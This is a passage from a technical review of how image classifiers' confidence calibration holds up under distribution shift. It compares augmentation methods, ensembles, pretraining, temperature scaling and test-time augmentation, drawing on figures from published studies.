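If ECE falls by 10 points and accuracy rises by 9, confidence has fallen by only 1 point, but if accuracy has not changed, the whole drop in ECE comes from lower confidence.

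Checking calibration on familiar images also helps, because a classifier that is underconfident on them can look well calibrated under shift, as the softened classifier did in the earlier temperature-scaling example.

### AugMix on corrupted images

Hendrycks and colleagues measured AugMix's calibration on CIFAR-10-C using RMS calibration error, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does. The figures below are percentages averaged over four network designs. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error on corrupted images, which is an upper limit on average confidence. This limit is close to the true average if the network is overconfident by a similar amount at all confidence levels.

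| Training | Error rate, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted | Highest possible confidence, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 94.0 |
| AutoAugment | 26.0 | 4.6 | 17.4 | 91.4 |
| Mixup | 23.5 | 13.9 | 11.4 | 87.9 |
| Adversarial training | 27.2 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 84.7 |
| AugMix | 12.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 96.0 |

AugMix had the lowest calibration error on both clean and corrupted images, probably mainly because it made fewer errors. On corrupted images, accuracy rose by 16.5 points and calibration error fell by 14.5, so lower confidence can explain little of the improvement in calibration.

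Adversarial training halved the calibration error on corrupted images with almost no gain in accuracy, so the network must have become less confident. However, its calibration error on clean images rose to 11.0%. Mixup's calibration error was 13.9% on clean images, higher than on corrupted ones. Only about 5% of its clean predictions were wrong, so overconfidence can explain little of that error, and most of it must be underconfidence.

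Hendrycks and colleagues found that calibration error on ImageNet-C stayed steady with ensembles and AugMix as corruptions became more severe, even though classification error rose. Confidence must therefore have fallen roughly as much as accuracy in that test.

*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) reports ECE for ensembles trained with AugMix. It was 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and 0.026 on CIFAR-10-C, and 0.030 on CIFAR-100 and 0.071 on CIFAR-100-C. These low values are partly due to ensembling.

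*Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (Matymov, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result. A pretrained ResNet-50 was fine-tuned with different augmentations and tested on ImageNet-C. AugMix and Mixup gave almost the same error rate (61.5% and 61.7%), but ECE was 0.156 with AugMix and 0.062 with Mixup. The AugMix network trained for fewer passes through the data, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, it suggests that AugMix may do little for calibration when it doesn't reduce errors.

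### Scans of fruit and photographs of skin

Khan, Bernatz and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios*, tested the effect of physical rotation. They scanned 16 pieces of fruit (kiwis, limes, apples and onions) with five types of MRI, then turned the arrangement by 90 degrees, repositioned the fruit and scanned it again. In another test, they outlined only the middle half of each fruit, as might happen when a scan misses part of an organ.

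Training with geometric transformations and alternative outlines lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on the partly outlined fruit from 0.142 to 0.092. On the rotated fruit, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose by about 3%. Khan and colleagues conclude that augmentation mainly makes a model's confidence more realistic and does less to help it tell the classes apart.

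The summary table in the same paper gives different figures, and they support this conclusion less well.

| Test | F1 without augmentation | F1 with augmentation | ECE without augmentation | ECE with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly outlined fruit | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Rotated fruit | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

ECE fell by 0.12 to 0.13 while F1 rose by 0.07 to 0.09. With four equally common kinds of fruit, F1 should be close to accuracy, so fewer errors could explain more than half of the improvement in calibration. Both sets of figures show that augmentation helped, but they differ in the size of the improvement and in what could explain it.

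The result is hard to apply to image networks. Khan and colleagues used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and gave it measurements of shape, brightness and texture instead of pixels. Some of these measurements, such as volume, hardly change when a fruit turns. The shifts also at least partly matched the training data, which included geometric transformations and varied outlines.

In *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, May, Caton and Dondio (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of EfficientNet, a convolutional image network pretrained on ImageNet, on photographs of skin lesions. AUC, the same score as AUROC in the product-inspection study, here measures how well a network ranks melanomas above harmless lesions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

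| Augmentation | Smaller network, AUC | Smaller network, ECE | Larger network, AUC | Larger network, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.050 | 0.884 | 0.021 |
| RandAugment | 0.866 | 0.021 | 0.876 | 0.018 |
| TrivialAugment | 0.880 | 0.018 | 0.884 | 0.017 |

Both augmentations lowered ECE and changed the ranking of lesions only slightly. ECE fell substantially for the smaller network but by at most 0.004 for the larger one, which was already well calibrated.

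However, the test images were a random tenth of the same dataset, so the study did not test reliability under shift. A low ECE is also easy to get when one class is rare. Harmless lesions outnumber melanomas by about 55 to 1 in this dataset, so a classifier that gave every photograph the same 1.8% chance of melanoma would have an ECE near zero but could not tell the two apart. AUC would be low for such a classifier, but only about 60 of the test images show a melanoma, so small differences in AUC mean little.

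### Rotation and translation alone

None of these comparisons isolates geometric augmentation. AugMix, RandAugment and TrivialAugment all include photometric operations, and Khan and colleagues varied the outlines of the fruit as well as its geometry. Matymov and colleagues come closer with two small experiments on CIFAR-10, one using only rotation and translation and the other using only translation.

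Their method, OPTIMA, learns the range of the transformations during training, as Augerino does, but it treats the range as part of a Bayesian model. Bayesian model selection prefers the settings under which the training labels are most probable, averaged over all plausible weights. This average is too hard to compute, so OPTIMA maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid T_\gamma(x_i), \theta)\Bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(\phi)\,\|\,p(\phi)\bigr)$$

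Here $T_\gamma$ is a random transformation, $\theta$ are the network's weights, and $\phi$ are the settings that control the transformations, such as the spread of the rotation angles. The first term rewards correct, confident predictions on transformed copies, as ordinary augmented training does. The other two penalise the learned distributions $q$ for moving away from the distributions $p$ chosen in advance. With a suitable $p(\phi)$, the last term keeps the range from shrinking to zero, as Augerino's reward for wide ranges does.

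Matymov and colleagues also suggest why careless augmentation might cause overconfidence. If a Bayesian method counts $K$ copies of one photograph as $K$ independent observations, then under simplifying assumptions its uncertainty about the weights is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so four copies would halve the uncertainty. This doesn't apply to ordinary augmented training, which averages the loss over copies instead of summing it.

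The experiment with rotation and translation used a ResNet-18 whose last layer learns a distribution over its weights. The fixed augmentation applied about 6 degrees of rotation and small translations.

| Augmentation | Accuracy, % | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 0.092 |
| Fixed rotation and translation | 80.7 | 0.088 |
| Learned rotation and translation | 81.4 | 0.017 |

Fixed geometric augmentation barely changed calibration, while learning the augmentation range cut expected calibration error (ECE) by about four fifths. Accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point, so if the original network was overconfident, nearly all of the calibration improvement came from lower confidence. The test images were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lower confidence would still be appropriate for tilted or blurred ones.

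In the translation experiment, Matymov and colleagues tested one kind of shift by showing the classifier photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They measured how often it was more uncertain about a house number than about an ordinary test image. Without augmentation this happened in 90.7% of pairs, compared with 93.8 to 95.6% with fixed translations and 94.5 to 96.5% with learned ones. Translation alone therefore made the classifier's uncertainty a better warning of unfamiliar images, even though house numbers are not translated versions of anything in CIFAR-10. The setting that gave the best warning lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 94.1% to 90.3%, but a narrower one did nearly as well and lowered it by only 0.2 points. This test can't measure calibration, because no answer the classifier can give for a house number is correct.

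On ImageNet-C, OPTIMA's tuning of other augmentations lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.062 to 0.045 with Mixup, but only from 0.059 to 0.058 with CutMix and from 0.156 to 0.149 with AugMix.

Invariance could also make calibration worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of foundation models for satellite images, compared how much 15 models' features changed under cloud, blur and noise with how much their ECE rose. Models whose features changed less tended to have larger increases in ECE, with a median rank correlation of 0.39. This is likely because the final layer receives only the features. If they hardly change when clouds cover a field, confidence hardly changes either, whether or not the answer is still right. The correlation was statistically significant in only 6 of 15 comparisons, and the study did not vary augmentation, so it does not show that augmentation harms calibration,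 but it is a reason to check calibration separately.

### Augmentation combined with ensembles

Ensembles gave the best calibration in most of Ovadia and colleagues' tests, but adding augmentation can make their calibration worse, even though it often helps single networks. Wen and colleagues trained three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with Mixup, which blends two images and their labels. Accuracy improved in every case, but calibration on ordinary test images got worse.

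This happens because both methods lower confidence. A Mixup image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog", so the network learns to give less extreme probabilities. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble also lowers confidence whenever its members disagree. If one network is 90% sure of "cat" and another 90% sure of "dog", their average is 50% for each. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, but its accuracy is usually higher than their average accuracy. Either method alone corrects some of a single network's overconfidence, but together they make the ensemble underconfident. Wen and colleagues saw the same effect with label smoothing, which softens every label by a fixed amount and doesn't transform the images.

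If this explanation is right, rotation, translation and flips should be safe to combine with ensembles, because they leave the label unchanged. Wen and colleagues make the same point about AugMix and cite earlier work in which ensembles trained with flips were better calibrated. But they did not isolate the effect of geometric augmentation, and they trained all their CIFAR networks with random crops and flips.

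The harm also largely disappears under shift. Networks become overconfident as corruptions get stronger, so the lower confidence is useful, and Mixup ensembles kept a low ECE on CIFAR-10-C. Wen and colleagues proposed CAMixup to correct the problem on familiar images. After each pass through the training data, it compares confidence with accuracy for every class on validation images, then applies Mixup only to the classes on which the network is overconfident. It applied Mixup to cats and dogs in most passes, but to cars and ships in fewer than a tenth. The table gives ECE in per cent for ensembles of four networks that share most of their weights.

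| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 1.02 | 2.6 | 2.96 | 7.1 |
| AugMix and Mixup | 1.71 | 2.8 | 4.19 | 4.8 |
| AugMix and CAMixup | 0.45 | 2.4 | 2.35 | 4.4 |

Adding Mixup to AugMix worsened calibration on both sets of clean images but improved it considerably on CIFAR-100-C. CAMixup calibrated better than either in all four comparisons and lost at most about half a percentage point of the accuracy that Mixup had added. On ImageNet, Mixup raised the ensemble's ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%, and CAMixup lowered it to 1.5%.

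*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) describes the same problem and offers a simpler remedy, which is to average the networks' predictions and then fit a single temperature to the result. This can work well on familiar images, but Wen and colleagues found that adding temperature scaling to CAMixup did not improve calibration on shifted ones. Raising an underconfident ensemble's confidence to suit clean images can even remove the lower confidence that helps on corrupted images.

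Another approach is to give each member of the ensemble a different augmentation. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) reports that this improves accuracy and calibration on familiar and shifted data. Its networks also train on some unaugmented images to avoid poor calibration on familiar data.

Wen and colleagues' reasoning suggests that an ensemble might again be underconfident if its networks are trained on geometric augmentations with softened labels. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) softens labels for random crops, lowering the target label's confidence as a crop removes more of the picture, because a tight crop may leave only a cat's ear. Combined with TrivialAugment, this gave single networks better accuracy and calibration than ensembles of five. However, Siedel et al. (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label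 Smoothing*, found that softening labels in this way helps less when training already combines several kinds of augmentation.

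## Are fine-tuned classifiers better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch?

Starting from a pretrained network also affects confidence. Early evidence came from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019), which compared networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on a small-image version of ImageNet and then fully fine-tuned. Pretraining reduced RMS calibration error from 6.4% to 2.9% on CIFAR-10, from 13.3% to 3.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 8.5% to 4.2% on Tiny ImageNet. Pretraining on photographs of places instead of objects worked almost as well on CIFAR-10 (3.1%).

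These test images all resembled the training images, so the experiment did not test calibration under shift. The pretrained networks needed only 10 or 20 passes through the new training images, compared with 100 for the networks trained from scratch. Long training tends to raise confidence, so some of the benefit may come from shorter training.

### 420 classifiers on natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues tested calibration under natural shifts with 420 classifiers across eight tasks. For each task, they trained six network designs from random weights and fine-tuned four foundation models (five on the medical tasks), including CLIP and DINOv2. They trained each model with each of five loss functions. The shifted images included mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays from another hospital system, and drawings and paintings for a classifier trained on photographs.

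The fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated on the shifted images than the networks trained from scratch, even when those networks had their confidence corrected after training by one of the best available methods. The advantage was clearest in the Brier score, but ECE improved too.

Model size does not explain the fine-tuned classifiers' better calibration. Among the networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and the same vision transformer was better calibrated when it started from DINOv2's weights than from random ones. The fine-tuned classifiers were also more accurate, which may explain part of their advantage.

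Fine-tuned networks still benefited from other corrections. One of the five loss functions combines label smoothing with a reward for less concentrated predictions. It halved ECE on two of the tasks compared with the standard loss in networks trained from scratch. In fine-tuned networks, it gave the best calibration under shift on six of the eight tasks when no correction was applied after training. With a correction after training, the choice of loss made no consistent difference.

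### Worse calibration on familiar images

Improving a classifier's calibration on shifted images often worsens it on familiar ones. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five of the eight tasks with networks trained from scratch, and with fine-tuned ones too. It was most striking with the correction that worked best under shift, which adds pictures of textures, such as bark or fabric, to the images used to fit the temperature. They used about one texture for every ten familiar images. A texture belongs to none of the classes, so its label gives every class the same probability, and a confident prediction on it raises the loss.

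In the shelter example, fitting the temperature to ten upright photographs gave 0.72, which left an ECE of 0.21 on the tilted ones. Suppose the developer adds one picture of bark, which the classifier labels "cat" with 95% confidence. Refitting then gives a temperature of about 1.06 and lowers ECE on the tilted photographs to 0.14. ECE on the upright photographs is 0.06 at either temperature, so adding the bark picture doesn't worsen calibration there. Higher temperatures, such as the 2 in the earlier table, do involve a trade-off between the two sets.

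The textures helped whether or not they looked anything like the task's images, and simple temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shift. This suggests that the benefit comes mostly from lower confidence in general. (Calibration images can also be transformed copies of familiar ones, which the next section covers.)

For ensembles, the same textures often made calibration worse. Ensembling already lowers confidence, and as with Mixup, adding another method that does so can lower it too much. The best results overall came from averaging three fine-tuned foundation models, each with its own temperature fitted to familiar images. Fitting one temperature after averaging instead improved calibration on familiar images but worsened it on shifted ones.

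### Networks that start out underconfident

ECE can even fall as images get worse. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs (ResNet-50, a vision transformer and Swin). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were underconfident, and ConvNeXt had a higher ECE than the vision transformer (0.094 against 0.038) despite being more accurate (86.2% against 81.8%).

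On ImageNet-C, the ECE of the older networks rose with the severity of the corruption, while that of the newer ones fell. The same happened under the natural shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, where ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

A classifier's ECE can fall under shift even if its confidence does not change. For example, suppose two classifiers have the same accuracy, but one is always 95% confident and the other always 80%. The table gives their ECE as photographs become more blurred. The last column gives the ECE of either classifier after temperature scaling on sharp photographs, which sets its confidence to 90%.

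| Photographs | Accuracy | ECE at confidence 0.95 | ECE at confidence 0.8 | ECE after scaling to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Slightly blurred | 80% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Very blurred | 70% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The cautious classifier, like the softened one in the earlier example, looks well calibrated on slightly blurred photographs only because its accuracy has fallen to the level of its confidence. On very blurred photographs, it is overconfident too.

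In real networks, initial caution may not be the whole explanation. Hekler and colleagues found that confidence rose relative to accuracy under shift in every network, but only slightly in the newer ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy also grows less if accuracy falls less, or if confidence falls with it.

Pretraining alone doesn't explain the underconfidence either. All three newer networks had been pretrained on the large version of ImageNet, but so had the older vision transformer, and its ECE rose under shift. Hekler and colleagues compared finished networks that differ in design, training and regularisation (measures against overfitting), and say separating these causes would take a much larger study.

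### Does more pretraining data help?

Hekler and colleagues present their result as a reversal of *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), which compared 180 models and found that the newest were both accurate and well calibrated. Much of the disagreement disappears after temperature scaling. Scaling reduced ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and from 0.038 to 0.021 for the vision transformer, which left ConvNeXt, the more accurate network, better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues recommend also examining scaled predictions, because overall over- or underconfidence can hide other differences between models.

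They also varied the amount of pretraining data for one family of networks, from 1.3 million images to 300 million. Accuracy rose, but ECE on ImageNet after scaling hardly changed. For one network it was 0.0185 with the smallest set, 0.0182 with the middle one and 0.0185 with the largest.

This seems to conflict with the large gains that Hendrycks and colleagues found on CIFAR, but the baselines differ. A network fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs has plenty of data even without extra pretraining, while CIFAR has 50,000 small training images. Hendrycks and colleagues also took their main measurements before temperature scaling, so part of the gain may be a difference in average confidence that scaling would remove.

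The result for familiar images doesn't rule out a benefit under shift. On several shifted versions of ImageNet, Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to be better calibrated. Pretraining often improves accuracy on shifted images, so it may improve calibration on them too.

A developer may have to choose between a more accurate network and a better calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues compared two such networks from one family, where the first had an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the second had an ECE 0.009 lower. Each network could pass its least confident predictions to a person at a fixed cost. The more accurate network cost less overall as long as it passed on up to about 70% of the images. So for the shelter, a small advantage in ECE would not justify many more wrong labels.

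### When temperature scaling backfires

The last column of the blur table also shows that temperature scaling can worsen calibration under shift. For the 95% confident classifier, scaling lowers confidence, which reduces ECE at every level of blur but doesn't eliminate it under shift. Scaling raises the 80% confident classifier's confidence, which corrects ECE on sharp photographs but increases it from 0 to 0.10 on slightly blurred ones and from 0.10 to 0.20 on very blurred ones. For this classifier, scaling increases ECE whenever accuracy is below 85%, the midpoint between the old confidence and the new one.

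Hekler and colleagues saw this with EVA. After temperature scaling on clean ImageNet images, its ECE was 0.018 higher than without scaling at corruption severity 4, and 0.034 higher at severity 5. Three more flexible corrections also made its calibration worse. Correction worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNetV2, a moderate shift. It still helped ConvNeXt there, but not on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

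Temperature scaling, by contrast, improved ResNet-50 and the older vision transformer on both natural shifts. This fits the blur example, since older networks are usually overconfident on familiar images and scaling lowers their confidence. It also fits Ovadia and colleagues' earlier results on corrupted photographs, where scaling helped overconfident networks but left considerable error. But when they tested ad-click prediction with some of the input categories replaced at random, the scaled model had a worse Brier score than the uncorrected one.

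A developer who fits a temperature below 1 should therefore expect the raised confidence to be wrong when accuracy drops in use. Leaving the network underconfident may be safer, although a person will then have to check more correct answers. Even after correction, the newer networks had lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift, so a harmful correction does not necessarily make a network the worst choice.

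### Medical images

The pattern on ImageNet did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues started from ImageNet weights and fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, BEiT and a vision transformer on four datasets, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans. They first trained the new head and then the whole network, with smaller changes to the early layers.

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. Minderer and colleagues, however, had found that non-convolutional networks were among the best calibrated on ordinary photographs. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks suit medical images because they are built to detect local patterns, such as edges and textures. The experiment does not test this explanation. The ECE on the ultrasound dataset is also imprecise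 because it is calculated from only part of the 780 images.

On skin lesion images with 15 kinds of corruption, ECE rose with the error rate for all four designs, including the two whose ECE had fallen on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE under corruption, and BEiT's rose the least. Since the designs were the same, Hekler and colleagues conclude that their unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar images.

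This is consistent with the advantage that Roschewitz and colleagues found for fine-tuning on medical tasks. A fine-tuned classifier can be better calibrated than one trained from scratch and still become overconfident when the images change. Hekler and colleagues had no medical networks trained from scratch, so they couldn't measure how much worse those would have been.

### Satellite images and unstable rankings

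*Beyond Accuracy*, the 2026 study of satellite images, finds that ranking pretrained models by their scores on clean images, as developers often do, is a poor guide to calibration under shift. The study trained linear probes on the frozen features of 16 models and tested the classifiers on images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five severities.

The study measures how stable a ranking is with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. From clean images to moderate cloud (severity 3), τ was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.07 for ECE. About 70% of pairs kept their order in accuracy but only about 54% in calibration, close to the 50% expected by chance. But accuracy rankings were not steadier under every shift. Under sensor noise of the same severity, τ for accuracy was only 0.05. Each value is imprecise because there were only 16 models.

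The table compares the models by what they were pretrained on. One of the 16 models used unlearned filters, so it is the closest in the study to a model without pretraining. The values are ECE, with the three shifts at severity 3.

| Features | Clean images | Cloud | Sensor noise | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Pretrained on ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
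| Filters without learning | 0.039 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

On clean images, calibration was nearly the same in all three rows. Under cloud and noise, classifiers using pretrained features were much better calibrated than those using unlearned filters, though the filters also gave about 10 points lower accuracy on clean images. Pretraining on satellite images gave worse calibration under shift than pretraining on ordinary photographs, even though the task was to classify satellite images. Nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence.

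Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images did not help. Under moderate cloud, it raised average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite models and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others. Replacing the linear probe with a Gaussian process, which averages over many possible classifiers, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar trade-off.

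Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions for a person to review improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to about zero as the shifts became severe. Average accuracy under the heaviest cloud was only 15%, which is too low for anyone to use the classifier, and its confidence scores are little help in detecting such conditions.

The comparison is weaker evidence about full fine-tuning, because the features stayed frozen. Full fine-tuning could make their response to cloud better or worse.

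### Augmentation as an unmeasured cause

None of these studies varied geometric augmentation during fine-tuning. Roschewitz and colleagues varied the starting weights, loss functions and corrections applied after training, while Hekler and colleagues used already trained networks on ImageNet and one fine-tuning procedure on medical images. We therefore don't know how much of the fine-tuned classifiers' advantage comes from pretraining and how much from augmentation, or whether adding rotated copies of the training images would increase it.

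Augmentation may well have contributed to the results. Hekler and colleagues list it as a possible cause of underconfidence in newer networks, which is plausible because some augmentations lower confidence, especially those that soften labels.

*Beyond Accuracy* found that satellite models were more overconfident under cloud, noise and blur than models for ordinary photographs. Differences in pretraining augmentation may be part of the reason. Photograph models often learn from blurred and recoloured copies, while many satellite models learn mostly from crops, flips and images with hidden parts. Geometric augmentation may protect confidence poorly against shifts unlike those used in training. But the two groups also differ in design, size and pretraining data, and the study did not test rotated, rescaled or shifted images, where the satellite models' crops and flips might have given them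 an advantage.

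## Can transformed images help without retraining the classifier?

The shelter may be unable to retrain its classifier because the vendor supplies only predictions or because the shelter lacks the original training images. Transformed images can still help. The program can average its predictions over several transformed copies of each new photograph, or the developer can use transformed validation images to correct the classifier's confidence.

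### Averaging over copies

Test-time augmentation runs a classifier $f$ on $N$ transformed copies of an image $x$ and averages the resulting probabilities:

$$\hat p(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(f(T_i(x))\bigr)$$

Each $T_i$ is a random transformation, such as a small rotation. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, points out that this relies on an assumption:

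$$\mathbb{E}_{T}[f(T(x))] \approx f(x)$$

The average output for the copies should be close to the output for the original. This makes averaging safe, but a perfect match would leave the prediction almost unchanged. Averaging helps when the original prediction depended partly on the object's exact position in the image. Azulay and Weiss found, for example, that moving a picture by one pixel can change its predicted class. If a network gives a cat photograph a 0.45 probability of "cat", and gives two slightly rotated copies 0.70 and 0.65, the average of all three is 0.60, which corrects the mistake.

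In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) averaged predictions over 30 copies of each ImageNet photograph, made by combining two flips, five crops and three sizes. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 76.9% for ResNet-50 and from 69.4% to 71.0% for ResNet-18. Both networks had been trained on flips and crops, so the copies mostly resembled their training images. Still, a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed for ResNet-18 were wrong after the change. Crops favour small or off-centre objects, so a picture's label could change from "palace" to "dome".

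They also used labelled images to learn a weight for each kind of copy. The weights learned on ImageNet excluded copies enlarged by 10%, but accuracy was about the same as with a plain average.

### Losses on small medical images

Medeiros tested averaging over transformed copies on three sets of medical images, with each image only 28 pixels wide. The copies combined flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees and mild crops with blur and changes in colour. The table gives the accuracy in per cent without averaging and, in brackets, the change in percentage points from averaging over 50 copies.

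| Model | Colon tissue | Skin lesions | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3 (−5.3) | 67.3 (−0.5) | 74.7 (−7.7) |
| Network without convolutions | 50.4 (−0.6) | 68.4 (−0.1) | 79.5 (−8.8) |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1 (−28.6) | 75.7 (−2.4) | 94.5 (−14.8) |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0 (−31.6) | 74.2 (+1.6) | 95.7 (−10.0) |

Averaging lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases, though three of the losses were under one percentage point. Geometric changes lowered accuracy more than intensity changes did. With 25 copies, ResNet-18's accuracy on blood cells fell to 90.1% with intensity changes, 88.1% with geometric ones and 85.4% with both.

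The paper's abstract describes the loss as growing with the number of copies, but its detailed results mostly show the reverse. On blood cells, ResNet-18 lost 21.1 points with one copy and 9.2 with ten. More copies cancel random differences between predictions, but they can't remove an error that most copies share. Suppose a network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9 for an upright cat but only 0.3 on average for rotated copies. Averaging the original with one copy gives 0.6, so the prediction is still right, but averaging it with fifty gives 0.31. Medeiros likewise found that including the original cut the small network's loss on colon tissue from 37.0 to 8.6 points with one copy, but helped much less with ten or more.

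Medeiros attributes the shared error mainly to batch normalisation, which rescales each signal $a$ inside the network to $(a-\mu)/\sigma$. The network stores the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ during training, which here used only untransformed images. If a signal averaged 10 with a spread of 2 in training but averages 8 on rotated copies, its rescaled average is −1 instead of 0, and later layers receive values they were not trained on. This fits Gunasekar's finding that a ResNet-18 that did not rely on stored statistics lost less accuracy on shifted images.

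However, normalisation can't be the whole explanation. The two models without it lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells, nearly as much as ResNet-18. Recalculating the normalisation statistics on transformed images cut ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 7.2 to 1.3 points (with ten copies and the original), but made results worse on colon tissue. A simpler explanation may be that none of the models had learned to recognise transformed images.

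The results may not apply to larger images or pretrained networks. Rotating a 28-pixel image by 15 degrees resamples most of it, and the resulting smoothing can erase details only a pixel or two wide. Medeiros trained every model from scratch and acknowledges that pretrained networks may have more robust statistics. The study also used only the benchmarks' own test images, so it does not show whether averaging would help on images that were already rotated or blurred.

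### Learning which copies to trust

Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, used transformed copies of images to correct a classifier's confidence rather than improve its accuracy. They fine-tuned a foundation model for CT scans to detect blood clots in the lungs (pulmonary embolism) and bleeding in the skull. They then froze the model and used only its output probabilities, as a hospital with a commercial product would have to.

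Their method, DualTTA, makes 18 copies of each scan. Three kinds of change are geometric (scaling, rotation and shearing) and three imitate problems in taking the scan (motion blur, noise and missing measurements), each at three strengths. With $p_0$ for the prediction on the original and $p_m$ for the prediction on copy $m$, the method computes

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{18}\theta_m p_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{18}\theta_m}, \qquad \tilde p = (1-\omega)\,p_0 + \omega\,\hat p$$

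The weights $\theta_m$ cannot be negative, and a copy that gives misleading predictions can get a weight of zero. The number $\omega$ sets how far the final prediction moves from the original prediction towards those of the copies. Le and colleagues fitted the weights and $\omega$ on about 2,000 labelled validation scans per task by minimising the negative log-likelihood.

If blending would change the predicted class, the method reduces $\omega$ for that scan until the class stays the same, unless the copies' combined prediction is more than 0.10 more confident than the original. Suppose $\omega$ is 0.8 and the original prediction is a 60% chance of disease. If the copies' combined prediction is 35%, its confidence in "healthy" is 65%, only 0.05 above the original's confidence, so the method reduces $\omega$ until the blended prediction is 50%. If the combined prediction is 20%, its confidence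 is 80%, so the class changes and the final prediction is a 28% chance of disease.

DualTTA combines the separate weights from Shanmugam and colleagues with the blending from *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* (2023). The table shows averages over three trained networks, except for the ensemble, which combines all three.

| Method | Lung clots, ECE | Lung clots, Brier | Bleeding, ECE | Bleeding, Brier |
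|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 0.239 | 0.231 | 0.051 | 0.081 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.231 | 0.032 | 0.076 |
| Ensemble | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Plain average over copies | 0.161 | 0.198 | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| DualTTA | 0.109 | 0.185 | 0.029 | 0.074 |

DualTTA cut ECE by 54% on lung clots and 43% on bleeding, but temperature scaling did almost as well on bleeding. DualTTA's clear advantage was on lung clots, where the classifier was already poor, with an AUC of only 0.65. Combining transformed copies did not consistently improve AUC on either task.

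About 24% of the lung scans show a clot. Predicting a 24% chance of a clot for every scan would give a Brier score of 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.18 (counting only the probability of disease, as the paper appears to do). DualTTA scores about the same, so better calibration did not make this classifier very useful.

Temperature scaling may have failed on lung clots because it moves a two-class probability towards or away from 50% but never across it, so it can't correct a classifier that gives many healthy scans a 55% chance of disease. The older Platt scaling method can also shift all the log-odds up or down. It might have fixed this without transformed copies, but the study did not include it.

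### Why averaging helped in one study and hurt in the other

Medeiros mainly measured accuracy, while Le and colleagues measured calibration. Both studies found that plain averaging improved the calibration of a badly calibrated classifier and worsened that of a well calibrated one. In Medeiros's study, ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.039 for ResNet-18 on skin lesions but rose from 0.011 to 0.136 for the small convolutional network on blood cells.

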